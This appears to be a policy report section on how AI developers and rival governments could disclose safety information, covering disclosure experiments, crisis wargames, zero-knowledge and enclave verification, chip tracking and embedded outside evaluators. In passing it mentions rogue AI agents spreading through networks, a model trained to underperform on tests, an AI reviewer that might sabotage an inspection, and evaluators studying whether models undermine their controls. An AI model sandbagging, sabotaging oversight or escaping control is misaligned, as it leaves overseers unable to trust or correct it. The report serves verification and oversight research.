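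The hardest warning to send is about a model that nobody outside the company knows exists. Leaving out the model's name helps only a little, because the recipient can compare what the intruding model did with what published models can do. If it did far more, the recipient will conclude that the sender has a stronger system it hasn't released. Staying silent would not prevent that conclusion if the recipient discovered the intrusion independently.

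## Experiments, simulations and surveys on disclosure and trust

The earlier examples used invented probabilities for how much a company's silence or a late warning would shift an official's estimate. Experimenters have measured how people respond to silence and to conciliatory acts in other settings, and role-playing exercises have put officials and analysts into imagined AI crises. But no published experiment appears to vary an AI safety disclosure and measure both the fear of catastrophe and the fear of dominance.

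### Whether people treat silence as bad news

Disclosure theory predicts that readers will assume the worst about whatever a sender leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. The sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can report it or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. In theory, a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1, so any sender with a higher number should report it.

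The senders reported favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones more often than the theory predicts. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting when senders reported nothing, at least until they had repeated feedback on their guesses.

Suppose receivers guess 2.5 whenever they hear nothing. A sender with a 1 or a 2 then does better by staying silent, so the true average among silent senders is 1.5, one point below the receivers' guess. An AI developer with a mediocre safety record could gain from silence in the same way if its readers were equally trusting.

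A rival government may be less trusting of silence than the players in the laboratory were. American officials were too suspicious of Iraq, but Iraq had a record of deception, and the players had no such history. Feedback is also much scarcer in international politics, where a government may wait years to learn what a rival's silence concealed, if it ever does.

The game also made silence easy to notice, because the receiver knew that the sender had a number and had chosen not to report it. Readers of a system card can notice a missing test only if they know which tests a careful developer would have run. Everyone in the game also agreed on which numbers were good news, whereas readers of AI disclosures often disagree about this. The experiment is good evidence that people can be too relaxed about missing information, but it doesn't show which fear a missing AI safety report would raise.

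### Whether reassurance reaches the people who need it

Theories of international relations often assume that a conciliatory act is convincing if it requires a large enough sacrifice, because a hostile state would not make that sacrifice. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) argue that the effect also depends on the observer. In their two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the people who revised their beliefs most were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals drove opinions further apart.

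A hypothetical example shows how the same concession can narrow or widen the gap between two readers' views of a rival. Suppose a trusting reader puts the chance that the rival is hostile at 30 per cent, and a suspicious reader puts it at 80 per cent. Both believe a peaceful state would make the concession 60 per cent of the time and a hostile one 20 per cent of the time. When the rival makes the concession, their estimates fall to about 13 and 57 per cent, and the gap narrows slightly. But if the suspicious reader believes a hostile state would make the concession 55 per cent of the time, as a trick, that reader's estimate falls only to about 79 per cent and the gap widens.

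Kertzer and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated scepticism, the tendency to dismiss information that conflicts with one's general outlook. But Patell and Guest point out that an aggressor gains by looking restrained, so the suspicious reader in the example need not be biased. Either way, a developer would have trouble reassuring the officials who most fear its country.

People may also give threatening acts more weight than friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment, compared how a representative sample of the US public reacted to a state that mobilised troops and to one that withdrew them. Respondents took mobilising a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory.

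If people read AI disclosures the same way, an impressive hacking score would alarm them more than a decision to withhold the model would reassure them. Several Chinese commentators on Mythos reacted much like this. But both studies are about American readers and military threats. Neither tests a message about accidents, which a suspicious reader might believe more easily because an accident would hurt the sender too.

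The surveys are more informative about governments than one might expect, even though ordinary citizens do not decide how to answer a rival's AI programme. In studies that gave politicians or officials the same experimental treatments as the public, the two groups generally responded similarly.

### What players do in simulated AI crises

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. It began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and gained more fixed rules the following year. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years reported that AI races destabilised the simulated world, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and governments were hard to align.

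These observations fit the race models, but they are weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. The facilitators described patterns they noticed across many games, and did not compare games in which rivals had to publish their safety work with games in which they could hide it. Players who lacked information about one another may have raced harder for that reason, or because the game was about a race.

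RAND, an American research institute, has run a series of shorter exercises called Infinite Potential about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at every intellectual task. Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, and participants play senior officials advising the US president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence reports that China's leaders have begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

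Given the same information, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend speeding up American AI or countering China's, while those who emphasised safety risks were more willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. A disclosure that changed an official's priorities could therefore change his recommendations. But the players seem to have had these priorities before they played, and Predd and colleagues do not say how many were in each group.

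The players also wanted to know whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. A rival's published capability figures would directly affect that judgment about lasting advantage. But in the exercise, all the players were on the American side and the news about China came from American spies, so no player had to interpret a document that a Chinese laboratory had chosen to publish.

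*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of the incident channel. In its scenario, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through the world's computer networks. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times, and exercises in the series have 10 to 16 participants, which implies 40 to 64 people in all.

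The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they put great weight on finding out quickly who was behind the attack. This supports the case for prompt warnings between governments, since a response designed for a Chinese attack could be disastrous if the cause was an accident. But the organisers told the players who was responsible. In a real crisis the explanation might come from Beijing, and officials would have to judge whether it was true.

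*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent and larger exercise. In ten sessions, 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The purpose was to learn how the United States should prepare for such a crisis. The exercise was not meant to test a rival's safety disclosure, though the scenario would be useful for that.

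The Washington research institute CNAS (2026) recommends an exercise on when and how the US government might try to block a Chinese AGI programme. If the organisers gave a credible Chinese safety report to only some teams, they could also learn whether evidence of care made intervention seem less urgent or evidence of progress made it seem more urgent.

### What surveys ask

Public surveys cover more countries than the games, but their questions tend to combine different fears. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares attitudes to regulation in several countries, including China and the United States. People who saw AI as riskier, thought its effects on society were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally more strongly preferred rules that put safety before innovation.

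Worry about AI in China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, did not come with a general preference for international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. The Chinese result could reflect confidence in their own government or distrust of others. It is not good evidence that they fear American dominance, because someone who had never thought about American AI might answer the same way.

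*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey about military AI, asks more specifically whether people agree that "we risk losing control over our lives" as AI takes over decisions, and that unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence. The first statement could equally describe a bank's software refusing someone a loan or an AI escaping its developer. The second is closer to the fear of catastrophe, but a respondent could also agree with it because she expects a hostile government to use AI as a weapon.

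This ambiguity matters when researchers compare countries. Suppose that 60 per cent of survey respondents in both China and the United States call advanced AI dangerous, but most of the worried Chinese are thinking of American power and most of the worried Americans are thinking of accidents. An American company that published its models' hacking scores to show how carefully it had tested them might reassure Americans and alarm the Chinese, even though the survey found both equally worried. It is unclear whether any recent survey in both countries has asked separately about fear of losing control of AI and fear of the other country's lead.

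### An experiment that would measure both fears

Researchers could measure the trade-off directly by randomly assigning participants to read one of five versions of the same safety report. Chinese participants would read about an American company, and American participants about a Chinese one.

| Version | What participants read |
|---|---|
| No mention | The company has built a powerful new model |
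| Refusal | The same, and the company has declined to publish a safety report |
| Care only | A report on which dangers the company tested for, who can stop the model and how staff report accidents, with no scores |
| Care and high scores | The same report, with results that put the model well ahead of any in the reader's country |
| Care and low scores | The same report, with results that put the model well behind |

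The first two versions differ because players in Jin and colleagues' game were often too trusting when information was missing. A reader may not think about a safety report until someone mentions that the company refused to publish one. The two sets of scores are necessary because capability figures aren't always alarming, and low scores could ease the fear of dominance if a reader had imagined a much stronger model.

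Each participant would then estimate, from 0 to 100 per cent, the chance that the other country's AI will cause an unintended disaster in the next ten years. They would separately estimate the chance that the other country will use AI under its control to force their own country to give way on something important. They would also estimate which country was ahead and by how much, so that researchers could check whether the scores had changed participants' view of the race. Finally, they would choose between policies such as joint safety talks, tighter secrecy and faster development.

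Suppose readers of the "no mention" version put the chance of a disaster at 50 per cent and the chance of coercion at 40 per cent. If the report on care alone changed these estimates to 43 and 41, and adding high scores changed them to 42 and 50, the company should leave the scores out, because they would lower the disaster estimate by only one point and raise the coercion estimate by nine. But if the report on care alone left the estimates at 49 and 40, because readers believed it only when it included scores, the company would face a trade-off. Adding the scores would lower the disaster estimate by seven points but raise the coercion estimate by ten.

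If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the study would need about 610 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a four-point difference between two versions. With five versions and two countries, that is about 6,100 people. Detecting a four-point difference between a disclosure's effects on Chinese and American readers would take twice as many.

Researchers should ask participants how much they trust the other country about a week before they read the report, so that the questions do not affect how they read it. They could then test whether AI disclosures mostly reassure people who already trust the other country, as the experiments on the Iran agreement suggest. Few people read a system card in full, so a follow-up study should also use newspaper accounts of the report. A hostile newspaper might mention the scores and leave out the precautions.

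Political pressure could distort the Chinese answers. Participants might think it safer to express suspicion of the United States than trust in it, and foreign researchers would need an approved local firm to run the survey. Randomly assigning participants to different versions would help, because the same pressure would apply to every version and would largely cancel out in comparisons. It would not help if nearly everyone gave the patriotic answer regardless of what they had read.

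Officials are harder to recruit in large numbers, and exercises like RAND's could supply only part of the answer. Team members influence one another, so 119 people in ten sessions provide much less information than 119 people answering alone. If the session they attended explained a fifth of the variation in their answers, they would be equivalent to only about 37 independent participants. Organisers could learn more from the same people by having each read a randomly chosen version and answer the questions privately before the discussion.

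## Technical ways to prove one fact and reveal little else

A safety report without test scores is less alarming to a rival, but the rival may not believe it. Cryptographers and engineers are working on ways for a developer to prove one agreed claim while keeping the evidence secret. They need a property Daley calls filterability, which means that monitoring should separate the fact it has to establish from the secrets around it and let the inspected side check what it collects. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, though not across a whole monitoring system.

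### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

The INF Treaty's inspectors used instruments that revealed only narrow information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one that measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. A treaty that limited warheads themselves would need more, because inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead without a detailed scan, which would reveal the warhead's design.

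In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a solution in *Nature*. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, to use neutrons instead of numbers.

Suppose an inspector has one warhead she knows is genuine, perhaps because she picked it at random from a deployed missile, and wants to know whether another is the same. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead into a grid of detectors. The counts would normally form a picture of the warhead's inside, so the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring its expected total to 1,000. Where he expects 300 neutrons to get through, he loads 700. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up at about 1,000 and the inspector sees a blank image.

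The host could try to cheat by loading detectors to suit a fake. If the fake let 400 neutrons through at one point, he would load 600 there. To prevent this, he has to prepare both sets of detectors before the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which warhead. Half the time she will swap the sets, and the detectors will then read 900 behind the real warhead and 1,100 behind the fake. After five rounds with fresh detectors, a cheat has about a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection. These numbers are invented to illustrate the published procedure. The preloaded counts also have to vary randomly, as real neutron counts do, or the scatter in the totals would reveal part of the warhead's neutron image.

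Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico built a working version in 2016 and tested it on arrangements of small aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors held droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they had no electronics that either side could rig. The system distinguished matching arrangements from different ones without revealing how the cubes were arranged. The experiment did not involve a warhead, and a treaty inspection would be a much harder test.

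A match proves only that two objects are the same, so the method depends on having a genuine warhead to start with. This is a problem for AI because, although anyone can check whether two copies of a model are identical, nobody has a certified dangerous model to compare a new one with. An AI proof therefore has to show how a model performs in an agreed test.

### A pass or a fail from a hidden model

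Suppose an American company wants to show the Chinese government that its model stays within the networks it has permission to enter. In outline, the test could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on the test program and the pass mark, for example that the model strays in fewer than five of 1,000 simulated tasks.
2. The company publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, that would change if anyone altered the weights but does not reveal them.
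3. Each side contributes a random number, and together these numbers select the tasks. Because the company has already committed to its model, it cannot train the model on those particular tasks.
4. The program tests the model in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that runs agreed code on data its operator and users cannot read. Alternatively, the company runs the test on its own computers and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly.
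5. China receives "pass" or "fail". With an enclave, it also gets an attestation, a signed record of which code and hardware performed the computation. With a proof, it can check the mathematics itself.

A similar procedure can check how a company trained a model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), an enclave loads a saved part of the model and checks that its fingerprint matches the one the developer recorded during training. It then repeats a small block of the training. The enclave returns "fail" if a fingerprint doesn't match or if the new results differ from the recorded ones by more than a set tolerance.

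Enclaves are the quicker option. In 2024 Phala Network, a company that offers enclave computing, measured a slowdown of less than about 7 per cent for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chip. But the rival has to trust the hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains that an attestation's reliability depends on the chip vendor's master keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The main vendors, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, are American, so Beijing would have to believe that Washington could not obtain their keys.

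In this case the owner of the machine is also the party that might cheat. In October 2025 university researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from its enclaves, including attestation keys, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. With those keys, a company could forge a "pass". Both states could instead run the test in a neutral data centre, an idea that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces to earlier work on verifying training. The company would then have to send its most valuable model to a building it did not control.

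A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. China would have to trust only the mathematics and the checking software, which its own engineers could write. The company would have to trust that the proof software hides everything it should. With either method, China would also have to believe that the test was good and that the company had committed to the model it actually uses.

### What the proofs cost

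Zero-knowledge proofs of large models are slow to produce, though they are getting faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports measurements from a few trial runs of zkLLM, a system that proves a model's output without revealing its weights. *Sable* (2026) describes a faster system and compares it with zkLLM and a third system, FlashProve. Song's method and the one in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) save time by checking only random parts of the computation.

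| System | Model tested | Reported cost | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 34 seconds for 1,024 tokens, or 341 times an ordinary run | The weights |
| FlashProve | A much larger model that uses part of its weights at a time | 71 to 93 times the ordinary time to read in a prompt | Everything except the proven result |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | About the same as FlashProve for each parameter and token | No guarantee of secrecy yet |
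| Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Milliseconds | Less, because the proof opens some of the model's internal values |
| Song | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds | Weights and hidden reasoning, though the secrecy proof for this version is unfinished |

These figures come from different machines and measure somewhat different things, so the ranking is rough. They are discouraging for a company that wants to prove every answer its chatbot gives, but less so for a single safety test. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and the test requires 10 million tokens. At the speed *Sable* gives for FlashProve, one processor would produce the proof in about six and a half days. At the speed it gives for zkLLM, on an older processor, the proof would take nearly a year. A government could afford enough processors to finish either one sooner. The proof would probably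 take more computing than these estimates suggest, because FlashProve's speed was measured on short texts, and hacking tasks can involve much longer ones.

Song raises a more basic objection to systems like zkLLM and FlashProve. They prove results about a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and the copy can give different answers from the model the company runs. Song's own method works on the real model, but at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song is an independent researcher, and the paper is a recent preprint. The method was designed for customers who suspect a company of substituting a cheaper model, and a state trying to hide a dangerous model would have far more reason than such a company to look for gaps.

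*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) supports that caution. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use and found that 15 already had some commercial technology behind them, but he did not rate any of them adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

### When a test needs outside judgement

Many safety tests depend on something no computer program can settle. An expert may have to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, or a tester may have to try an attack on real equipment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether a developer can prove the result of such a test without revealing the secret data behind it. They prove that no method can do this for every such test, even if the checker is allowed as much time as the test itself takes, or somewhat more.

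One of their examples is a new drug. A company claims that its secret molecule passes a series of laboratory tests, and a possible partner wants proof. A dishonest company could pick a useless molecule, claim that it had passed, and otherwise do exactly what an honest company would do. Only the laboratory could expose the lie, so the partner would have to ask it about that molecule. Because the partner cannot tell in advance which companies are honest, it would also have to ask the laboratory about an honest company's molecule, and it can't do that without knowing the secret.

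The formal proof assumes that the test results are random, so nothing about the molecule helps to predict them. It rules out a general method, but a proof may still be possible for a particular test. A multiple-choice exam with a fixed answer key isn't affected, because a program can mark it. This limit matters most for the tests that come closest to real danger, where someone has to judge what a model's output would do in the world.

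Chiesa and colleagues also show a way round the problem. If the outside source cryptographically signs each of its answers, the developer can prove that the signed answers support its claim without showing the questions to the checker. However, the source still sees the questions, and both sides must trust it to be honest. Chinese officials would have little trust in an American biologist's signature, and the developer would not want a Chinese biologist to read its model's answers.

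Both governments might accept an AI judge. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes using a capable model as a trusted third party, with limits on its inputs and outputs and no memory of earlier cases. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) runs such judges inside enclaves, which again requires trusting the hardware. Each government could study the judge beforehand in a way it could not study a human expert. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers using AI to review a company's code and report only violations, but points out that someone might trick the reviewer into approving forbidden work, or that the reviewer might itself try to sabotage the inspection. Inspectors would also find it hard to confirm that the right review took place every time.

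### What a bare "pass" gives away

A perfect zero-knowledge proof still reveals that its claim is true, and sometimes the claim is alarming. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an American company has an unreleased model with serious hacking skills. He thinks a company with such a model would be 90 per cent likely to test its safeguards, and a company without one 10 per cent likely. When he hears that the company has passed such a test, his estimate rises to 69 per cent, although the proof revealed nothing about the model's skill.

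The dates of the tests can also reveal how quickly a company is finishing new models. If it proves a result after each one, on 3 March, 1 June and 20 July, a rival can see that the time between models has fallen from 90 days to 49. The company could hide this by publishing one result on the first of every month, whether or not it had a new model. But it would have to repeat old tests in months without one, and a rival might wait up to a month to learn of a failure.

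A rival can also work out an exact score from repeated yes-or-no answers. If it can choose a new pass mark each time, seven answers are enough to find any whole-number score from 0 to 100. The two sides therefore need to fix the pass mark in advance and limit how often either can change it. These limits will be awkward when models improve quickly and last year's pass mark no longer indicates danger.

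Failing to produce a proof also leaks information. In the systems Song criticises, whether a company can produce a proof for a given answer depends on small numerical details inside the model. Someone who asked enough questions and noted which answers lacked a proof could learn about those details. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds a related problem in methods where AI systems argue before a judge. Even an accurate record of the argument can gradually reveal a secret, and so can runs that stop early. The designers of a monitoring system would therefore have to count missed deadlines and cancelled tests as disclosures.

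### Weak, or dangerous but guarded

A developer might want to prove that its model is below an agreed danger threshold. A rival who believed this would have less reason to fear an accident or an attack. But the developer could commit to a weak model and keep a stronger one elsewhere, or train the model to do badly on the test. A cryptographic proof would not detect either kind of cheating, because it guarantees only that the test ran correctly on the committed model. Rivals also worry most about developers whose models really are dangerous, and those developers could not honestly make the claim.

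To rule out a stronger model, the rival would need to know about every large group of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI had located the sites housing about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it had looked only for large ones. They think satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model may need fewer chips, and a hidden site will be harder to find.

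A company with a dangerous model could instead prove that the model is well guarded, for example that it runs only on approved machines and that two people must authorise any copy. This would reassure an official who fears theft or escape, but it would confirm to one who fears dominance that the model exists and that the company is unlikely to lose control of it.

Cryptography can avoid that confirmation. A zero-knowledge proof can show that at least one of two statements is true without revealing which. A company could therefore prove that each of its declared models is either below the threshold or protected by the agreed safeguards. If every large developer had to prove this on the same dates, a rival would learn that none of the declared models was both dangerous and unguarded, but not which companies had dangerous models. The official who had put the chance of a hidden hacking model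 at 20 per cent would have no reason to change his estimate.

This would be better than announcing that a dangerous model exists, but it would not reduce the fear of dominance. It would also be expensive. Some safeguards are locks, guards and staff rules, so people would have to inspect them and sign their findings. If inspectors visited only the companies with dangerous models, the visits would reveal which companies had them. Companies with weak models would therefore have to maintain the same safeguards and open them to inspection.

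### Chips that report where they are

Chips can also help to verify an agreement, most simply by proving their location. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Beijing, because light would need about 30 milliseconds for the round trip. The check reveals nothing about what the chip is computing, but the location of a military data centre may itself be secret.

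American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling. The bill would have required exported advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China within American export limits. The regulator cited the lawmakers' demand for tracking, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

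Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either and should not have them, because hackers could exploit a hidden control. The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and it may have had a commercial motive, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But the suspicion was not absurd, because a chip designed to identify itself when a foreign government instructs it to might respond to other instructions too.

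Some proposed AI treaties openly combine verification with the power to disable chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four included kill switches alongside ways of verifying what chips do. Three included offline licensing, which can make a chip stop working unless an authority renews its permission. For a country buying the chips, such a device gives someone else the power to turn off its AI industry in a crisis. An American official might see the device as a guarantee against Chinese dominance, while a Chinese official might see it as a means of American dominance.

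A monitor that can only record should be easier to accept, especially if it sits outside the chip, where both sides can inspect it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes copying all the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre and storing a timed fingerprint of it. The inspecting state could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a similar system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. Because neither side would trust the other's chips, this system would rely on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring until zero-knowledge proofs become practical.

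The operator would still have to let an inspector's equipment handle its traffic, or show some of its work to an isolated auditing system. Simpler sensors would reveal less, but they would also provide weaker proof. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether electricity readings could expose hidden computation on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work, that figure fell to about 6 per cent. This is low enough to be useful, but the operator would have to give the work to the verifier or find a machine they both trusted to rerun it.

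## Joint research, outside evaluators and shared defences

Most of these technical proofs are not ready to be used between suspicious states. Until they are, developers and governments can limit what a disclosure gives away by choosing what to share and with whom. The rival then has to rely more on people's word than on mathematical proof, so it matters who those people are.

### Research with a rival

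American and Chinese researchers already study AI safety together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in joint research. It could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their harmful uses. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets outside AI, for instance if a study of how AI might attack a power grid required details of the grid's defences. It could also give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software both sides use. They rate four areas of research against these risks.

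| Area of joint research | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
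| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols suit cooperation best. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, though a state may push for standards that favour its own companies. Verification research looks for ways to check claims about a system, and this need not improve the system itself. The main danger is that one side hides a flaw in the verification method that later lets it fake compliance. The partners could reduce this risk by developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

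Evaluations are more sensitive because a good tester knows how to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A joint test of a model's hacking skill could pass on similar techniques, as well as expert knowledge of hacking. Bucknall and colleagues see much less danger in joint tests for false or biased answers.

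These ratings are judgements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. Cooperation in the safest areas reveals little about how well any particular developer controls its models. If American and Chinese researchers agree on what counts as an AI incident, a Chinese official still won't know whether OpenAI can contain its agents. But the agreement would make a later warning easier for her to understand.

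Joint research on control itself would do more to prevent accidents, but it might not ease the fear of dominance. If both countries receive the same new technique for keeping agents within their instructions, the country with the stronger agents gains more, so sharing knowledge equally could still worry the weaker side.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

A developer can also show its secrets to an outsider who publishes only conclusions. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

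Anthropic's reasoning closely follows the transparency–security trade-off. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company says it cannot publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access in return for public, reasoned conclusions. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

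Two unnamed people told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, and that both companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced terms close to what Amodei had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require them to remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR may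 say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that they can study only agreed models, periods and questions, and speak only to employees OpenAI has selected. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

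Apollo's publication rights are also narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can explain how these limits affect its conclusions.

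Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls it much more restrictive than such access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The programme's terms support the criticism, because an evaluator who can ask only agreed questions may miss a problem that the company has overlooked or prefers to hide.

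Even well-meaning evaluators may struggle to find out what happened. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The work took six days over three visits, and the investigators received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They told Reuters that when deciding what to include in their account, they had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators.

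### What the conclusions give away

An evaluator's conclusions can still reveal how capable a model is. A model may be safe because it is too weak to escape, or because the company would catch it if it tried. If the evaluator says which, a rival learns something about the model's strength. Otherwise, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses an Anthropic report that relies substantially on unpublished evidence. METR tries to mark which of its own conclusions depend on such evidence, so that readers know where they have to trust it.

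For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied several companies' most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. It wrote a private report for each company, asked which unpublished facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report. METR plans to repeat the studies periodically instead of whenever a company releases a model, so a rival cannot necessarily infer from a report's date that a company has just finished a new system. However, a company can refuse to let METR publish the facts a rival would most like to see.

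An evaluator that works for several companies holds many of their secrets, which makes it attractive to spies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information only certain staff can see. These rules are mainly meant to prevent leaks through conversations and computer systems, and a determined intelligence service would be harder to stop.

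### Whether a rival would believe them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which worries American experts. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that the companies could influence what evaluators report by controlling their access. A Chinese official would have further reasons to doubt an evaluator such as METR. It is American, so its staff must obey American law, and she may think they want the United States to stay ahead.

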